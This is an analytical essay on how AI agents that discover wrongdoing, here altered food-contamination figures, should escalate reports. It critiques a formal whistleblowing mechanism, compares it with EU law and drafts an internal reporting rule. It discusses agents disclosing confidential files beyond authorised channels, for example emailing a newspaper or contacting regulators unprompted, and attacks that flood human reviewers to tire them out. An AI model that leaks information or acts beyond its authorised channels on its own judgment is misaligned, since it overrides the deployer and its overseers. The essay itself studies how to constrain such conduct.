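A developer that bans unauthorised reports still has to decide which reports to authorise. Slavkovik and colleagues sketch one way to do this in formal notation, as part of their argument that some agents have a duty to escalate. The notation makes their rule precise enough to test on a case.

### From monitoring to sanctions

The mechanism starts with a monitor, which can be a person, an agent or an institution. Whenever the reporting agent acts, the monitor records who did what and when, the circumstances, the evidence, any allegation, any information the agent passed on, the channel it used and who the disclosure was about. The monitor then works out which rules applied to the agent and which it broke. Secrecy rules matter most, because Slavkovik and colleagues treat whistleblowing as rule-breaking that can be justified.

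The organisation divides its channels into those for ordinary interaction, such as the chat with the user, and those for reporting. It authorises some of the reporting channels for whistleblowing and gives each authorised channel a level: 0 for internal compliance, 1 for an independent auditor and 2 for a regulator.

Screening begins if the agent used an authorised channel to disclose secret information about the "producer". The agent must have had privileged access to the information through its role or the system, must allege non-trivial wrongdoing, and must have chosen a permitted level. The allegation must also be coherent, and no highly reliable evidence may contradict it.

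If the report passes, the institution replaces the agent's identity with a pseudonym, restricts access to the information, opens a case and sends the report to the level the agent chose. If the report fails but breaks secrecy through a reporting channel, the institution treats it as an unauthorised disclosure, applies a sanction and records the misuse so that someone can review the controls on that channel. Slavkovik and colleagues don't specify the sanction, but for an agent it might mean losing its email account.

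### The formula and the text disagree

This is the formula for a permitted level:

ProcOK(e) ≡ (ℓ(chan(e)) = 0) ∨ (Urgent(e) ∧ ℓ(chan(e)) ∈ {1, 2})

Here e is the report, chan(e) is its channel, ℓ is the channel's level, ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". Under this rule, an agent may always report to internal compliance, but it may report to the auditor or the regulator only if the matter is urgent.

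Suppose the food company's agent reports the altered figures to the compliance office on 1 March and nobody replies. The food is in cold storage, so nobody is in danger yet. In April a new session of the agent, working from the case record, writes to the company's authorised auditor. The auditor is at level 1 and the matter is not urgent, so the report fails the test. Because the report contains confidential files, the institution classifies it as an unauthorised disclosure and sanctions the agent.

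But the handling instructions that follow the formula also allow escalation when level 0 "fails to act within policy-defined bounds". The institution applies those instructions only to reports that have passed screening, so it never applies them to the April report.

Slavkovik and colleagues may have meant that the institution should move a neglected case upwards, rather than the agent. The formula would then be right, because the agent would never need to write again. But someone outside the compliance office that didn't respond would have to move the case, and no one has that role in the mechanism.

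If the agent itself may escalate, the condition should be:

ProcOK′(e) ≡ (ℓ(chan(e)) = 0) ∨ (ℓ(chan(e)) ∈ {1, 2} ∧ (Urgent(e) ∨ Failed₀(e)))

Failed₀(e) is true if the case record shows that level 0 received a report on the same matter and did not act before its deadline. This matches the handling instructions, but it lets the agent skip the auditor and go straight to the regulator when the compliance office does not act. To keep the auditor in between, a stricter version would require either urgency or a failure at level n − 1 before the agent could report to any level n above 0.

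The correction needs a case record, but the mechanism opens a case only for reports that break a secrecy rule. If the compliance office is entitled to see the laboratory's files, the agent breaks no secrecy rule by sending them. Its report then counts as neither whistleblowing nor an unauthorised disclosure, so no case opens and no deadline starts. The institution should therefore open a case for every report to level 0.

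The mechanism also has a gap for email, because it counts a message as an unauthorised disclosure only if the message went through a reporting channel. If the company classes email as ordinary interaction, the agent could email the figures to a newspaper and the mechanism would have no category for it, although Slavkovik and colleagues clearly want to prevent this. A rule based on the recipient instead of the type of channel would cover this case.

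The evidence test is also weak. An allegation that the managing director ordered the lower figures would pass if no reliable file contradicted it, and the same test applies to reports to the compliance office and to the regulator.

### Where the deploying company falls

Even with the correction, the mechanism is stricter than Article 10 of the EU Directive, which requires neither urgency nor a failed internal report. It is closer to the Council's rejected "shall first" draft, but with fewer exceptions. It has no public tier, so an agent has no further reporting route if the regulator ignores its report. The independent auditor at level 1 has no exact counterpart among the Directive's routes.

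The mechanism covers wrongdoing by the producer but not by the user, and it is unclear which the food company is. Slavkovik and colleagues first define the producer as the organisation that developed the agent, and the user as whoever owns it, uses it or is served by it. Under these definitions, the food company is a user, and a report about its contamination figures would raise a question about exceptions to confidentiality. In the formal part, however, the producer includes the deploying organisation, so the same report would count as whistleblowing.

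The second definition is more useful for workplaces, but it can still be hard to apply. The employee who asked for the table is a user, so if that employee changed the figures, the report could concern the user, the producer or both. The mechanism allows only one answer per report, and an agent that doesn't know who changed the figures cannot choose. A rule for workplaces should cover the deployer and everyone acting for it, and should let the agent report without naming a culprit.

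### An illustrative rule

The draft below is only an illustration. No developer or legislator has adopted it, and a deployer would need to adjust the time limits. As before, "inside" means the people the deployer has authorised, and the case owner is the employee the deployer has appointed to take over the agent's findings.

1. The agent reports a discrepancy if at least two records disagree, the difference could point to a serious breach, and neither the user nor the checks within the agent's task can explain it. The agent does not ask the user if the records suggest that the user is involved. It mentions weaker signs to the user and takes them no further.
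2. The agent sends its report to the first recipient named by the deployer, or to the second if the records point to the first. The second recipient must not answer to the first.
3. The reporting system, which the agent cannot change, starts a clock when it delivers the report. It alerts the second recipient if nobody has acknowledged the report after seven days, and the case owner if nobody has after 14. It alerts the case owner again if nobody has decided the case after three months.
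4. A report is urgent if the records suggest that people could suffer physical harm within seven days and that someone can still prevent it. The system then telephones both recipients, the case owner and an on-call manager at once.
5. Neither the agent nor the system sends a report outside the organisation until the case owner has opened the original records and approved both the message and its recipient.
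6. If the deployer has named no recipient, the agent tells the user, refuses any part of the task that would further the breach and gives its reasons. It contacts nobody else.

The first clause replaces the Directive's "reasonable grounds" with a condition an agent can check. The condition is deliberately easy to meet because the report stays inside the organization. For reports that go outside it, the draft relies on the case owner's belief.

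The second clause replaces Article 9's "impartial person or department" with a specific address. The agent needs one because it may have only a staff directory, whereas a clerk can ask a colleague which person handles complaints and whether that person is friendly with the director.

### Why the agent should not keep the deadline

Under the Directive, the reporting person can notice that three months have passed. Language models have no internal clock and have to infer the time from what they read. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work on 222 tasks for set periods, from about a minute to 60 hours. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 missed the requested time by a typical factor of 2.9. When it had 16 times as long for the same task, it worked only 1.9 times as long.

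OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra missed by a factor of only 1.2, so this weakness may not last. Working for an hour is also a different skill from remembering a deadline next week. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to the second skill, which was whether agents knew when earlier information had gone out of date. Even when every message carried a timestamp, none of the models, which are now more than a year old, scored above 65% for agreement with human judgement, where guessing scores 50%.

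Even an agent with a perfect sense of time would miss the deadline if its session had already ended, but an ordinary calendar program would not. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko kept their timer outside the agent's working environment, where the agent could neither see nor change the recorded time, and a reporting system should do the same.

### What counts as urgent

Slavkovik and colleagues' formula lets a report bypass the compliance office only if it is urgent, but they don't define urgency. A broad definition would let almost every report go to the regulator. The Directive's phrase, "imminent or manifest danger", is not much more precise.

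The draft therefore treats a case as urgent if harm could happen before the ordinary deadline expires. This definition leaves out slow environmental damage and all financial loss, however large, so a company that handled chemicals or pensions would need a different one.

### Whether the human decision is a real check

The Directive has no equivalent of the fifth clause, because a human makes the report anyway. For an agent, the clause is only as useful as the attention the case owner gives it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding tool approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Anthropic gave this figure while explaining why it had made a mode with less manual review the default. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness, but a person who approves almost everything may stop reading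 the requests.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found signs of this among people who review code written by agents. Of the reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% became more likely to approve and 35% less likely. Their comments also suggested they were scrutinising the code less. A case owner who sees mostly false alarms could develop the opposite habit and reject everything.

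The usual remedy is to ask people less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's view that agents should escalate only higher-impact or uncertain actions to human reviewers. Similarly, the draft brings in the case owner only when a report is urgent, when the recipients have not responded, or when someone wants to send a report outside. The same document describes Google DeepMind's work on attacks designed to tire reviewers out. At the food company, someone could plant twenty trivial discrepancies in the register so that the compliance office stops reading carefully before the real one arrives.

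The choice of case owner matters too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that nobody who benefits from approving an AI system's output should oversee it. With a report of wrongdoing, the danger is usually that the case owner benefits from rejecting it, so someone whose bonus depends on deliveries leaving on time would be a bad choice.

### Refusing when there is no channel

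A person in a company without an internal channel can go to an authority, but the draft only lets the agent refuse, so someone has to decide whether the user may overrule that refusal. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that a machine should always give reasons for refusing and that the user should sometimes make the final decision. In this scheme, a user may override a refusal based on illegality after a dialogue with the machine, by showing authority and accepting liability. The user may not override a refusal that protects other people, because those people cannot consent to the risk.

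The agent's refusal to copy the lower contamination figures into its table should stand, because customers are at risk. If the altered records concerned the weight of a package, the user could insist. Letting the user insist seems too generous when the user may be the person committing the fraud, since a promise to accept liability is easy to make for someone who expects never to be caught. The draft allows no override, but the user can still produce the missing retest record. Without a record, an honest user has to finish the table by hand.

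### Four versions of the food case

The table compares three sets of rules and counts the food company as the producer. In the last three rows, the laboratory's own files contradict the register for six batches, all of which originally tested over the limit, and the agent has found no retest.

| Situation | Human clerk under the Directive | Slavkovik and colleagues' formula as written | Draft rule |
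|---|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence: one figure looks too low and the laboratory's file is missing | Compliance office or authority, if the suspicion is reasonable | Compliance office | User only |
| Strong evidence and a working channel, with the food in cold storage | Compliance office or authority | Compliance office | User if not implicated, then compliance office |
| The same, but the compliance office never replies | Authority at any time | Compliance office only | Second recipient, then the case owner, who may go to the authority |
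| A contaminated batch leaves today | Authority at once, and probably the public | Compliance office, auditor or regulator | Everyone on the internal alert list at once |

When the evidence is weak, the draft works well if the user is honest, because the user may know that the laboratory keeps that file on paper. But a careful fraudster would also leave no original, and if the user is the fraudster, nobody else sees the agent's question.

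A lower threshold would catch some of these cases but produce many more false reports. In the invented example of 1,000,000 tasks, suppose it let the agent find 99 of the 100 real breaches instead of 90, but raised the share of innocent tasks it flagged from 0.1% to 1%. The company would receive about 10,100 reports instead of 1,090, or roughly 1,000 more for each additional breach found. With a monthly list of weak signs, the compliance office would have only a few minutes of reading and might notice that files go missing only when the figures are low. But it would learn this weeks late, so the list would be little use for fresh food.

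The draft works best when the evidence is strong and the channel is functioning. The compliance office checks the paper files, confirms the alteration and blocks the six batches. If earlier batches have already left the company's control, the company must follow Article 19 of the European Union's general food law, Regulation (EC) No 178/2002. A food business with reason to believe that its food breaks the safety requirements must immediately start withdrawing it from the market and inform the authorities. The agent therefore never has to write to them.

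But the compliance office may reply promptly and be wrong. If someone writes "retest, closed" without opening the paper files, the clock stops and the draft treats the case as settled. The second recipient could recheck one in ten of the closed cases. In the invented example, the reviewer rejects about 959 flags, nine of them real breaches. Rechecking a random tenth would take 96 reviews and find, on average, about one of the nine. The deployer could find more by choosing cases that involve people's health.

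### When nobody replies

If the compliance office ignores a report made on 1 March, the system alerts the second recipient on 8 March and the case owner on 15 March. The case owner can then open the files and write to the authority. This is much faster than the Directive's three months. But it depends on the courage of one employee, in a country where the courts may do little to protect them.

The deployer could instead let the system write to the authority automatically when nobody responds to its reports. Suppose recipients ignore 10% of reports, whether or not the breach is real. Of the 1,090 flags in the example, about nine real breaches and 100 false alarms would go to the authority. Silence would be more informative if guilty companies ignored reports more often than innocent ones. If they ignored half of the real ones, the authority would receive 45 real breaches and 100 false alarms,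 so about 31% of the reports would be right. A food safety authority might accept that share of false alarms about unsafe food, but probably not about paperwork.

Automatic reports have a worse weakness. A guilty company can easily avoid them by acknowledging each internal report and closing it, so the trigger would mostly catch disorganised companies rather than those with something to hide.

An outside auditor as second recipient, an idea borrowed from level 1 in Slavkovik and colleagues, would be harder to bypass than the compliance office. The auditor would see every unresolved case and a sample of the closed ones. The company would have to pay the auditor and share confidential files under contract. This would still not be a guarantee, because the auditor would depend on the company for its fee.

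### When the lorry leaves at four

Suppose the agent finds the altered results at two o'clock and the lorry leaves at four. The system telephones everyone on its list, and anyone who answers can stop the lorry. The message should cover the whole batch, because Article 14 of EU food law presumes that if some of a batch is unsafe, all of it is, unless a detailed assessment finds no evidence that the rest is unsafe.

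Under the draft, the food leaves if nobody answers. This is the draft's worst result, and the formula does better here because it would let the agent alert the regulator at once. The deployer could add an exception for emergencies in which every call goes unanswered. Such a narrow exception would let few honest mistakes through. If 1% of the 1,090 flags were urgent and 10% of those went unanswered, the authority would receive about one message per million tasks. That figure excludes deliberate deception. Anyone who could forge two records and a delivery note, and who knew when the managers were on a plane, could make the company report itself. Even with the exception, the authority might not open the message before four.

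A better change would be to let the agent put a hold on the batch in the warehouse system. The food stays where it is, no confidential information leaves the company, and a person can reverse the decision. In the invented example, only about 8% of the agent's flags are correct, so the company would delay about 11 lorries carrying safe food for each contaminated one it stopped. That delay is reasonable for frozen peas, but it could ruin a load of fresh fish, so the deployer might insist on stronger evidence before a hold. Someone could also plant evidence to disrupt deliveries. The hold should not expire overnight, because the lorry would then leave in the morning before anyone had looked at the results.

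If the food has already left, the company must withdraw it and inform the authority once it has "reason to believe" that the food is unsafe. A manager who has read the alert would find it hard to deny having such a reason. It is less clear whether the company has one when only its agent has read the figures and nobody has answered the agent's calls. If courts decided that it does, companies would have a strong incentive to answer the alerts, though some might instead choose an agent that never compares the two files.
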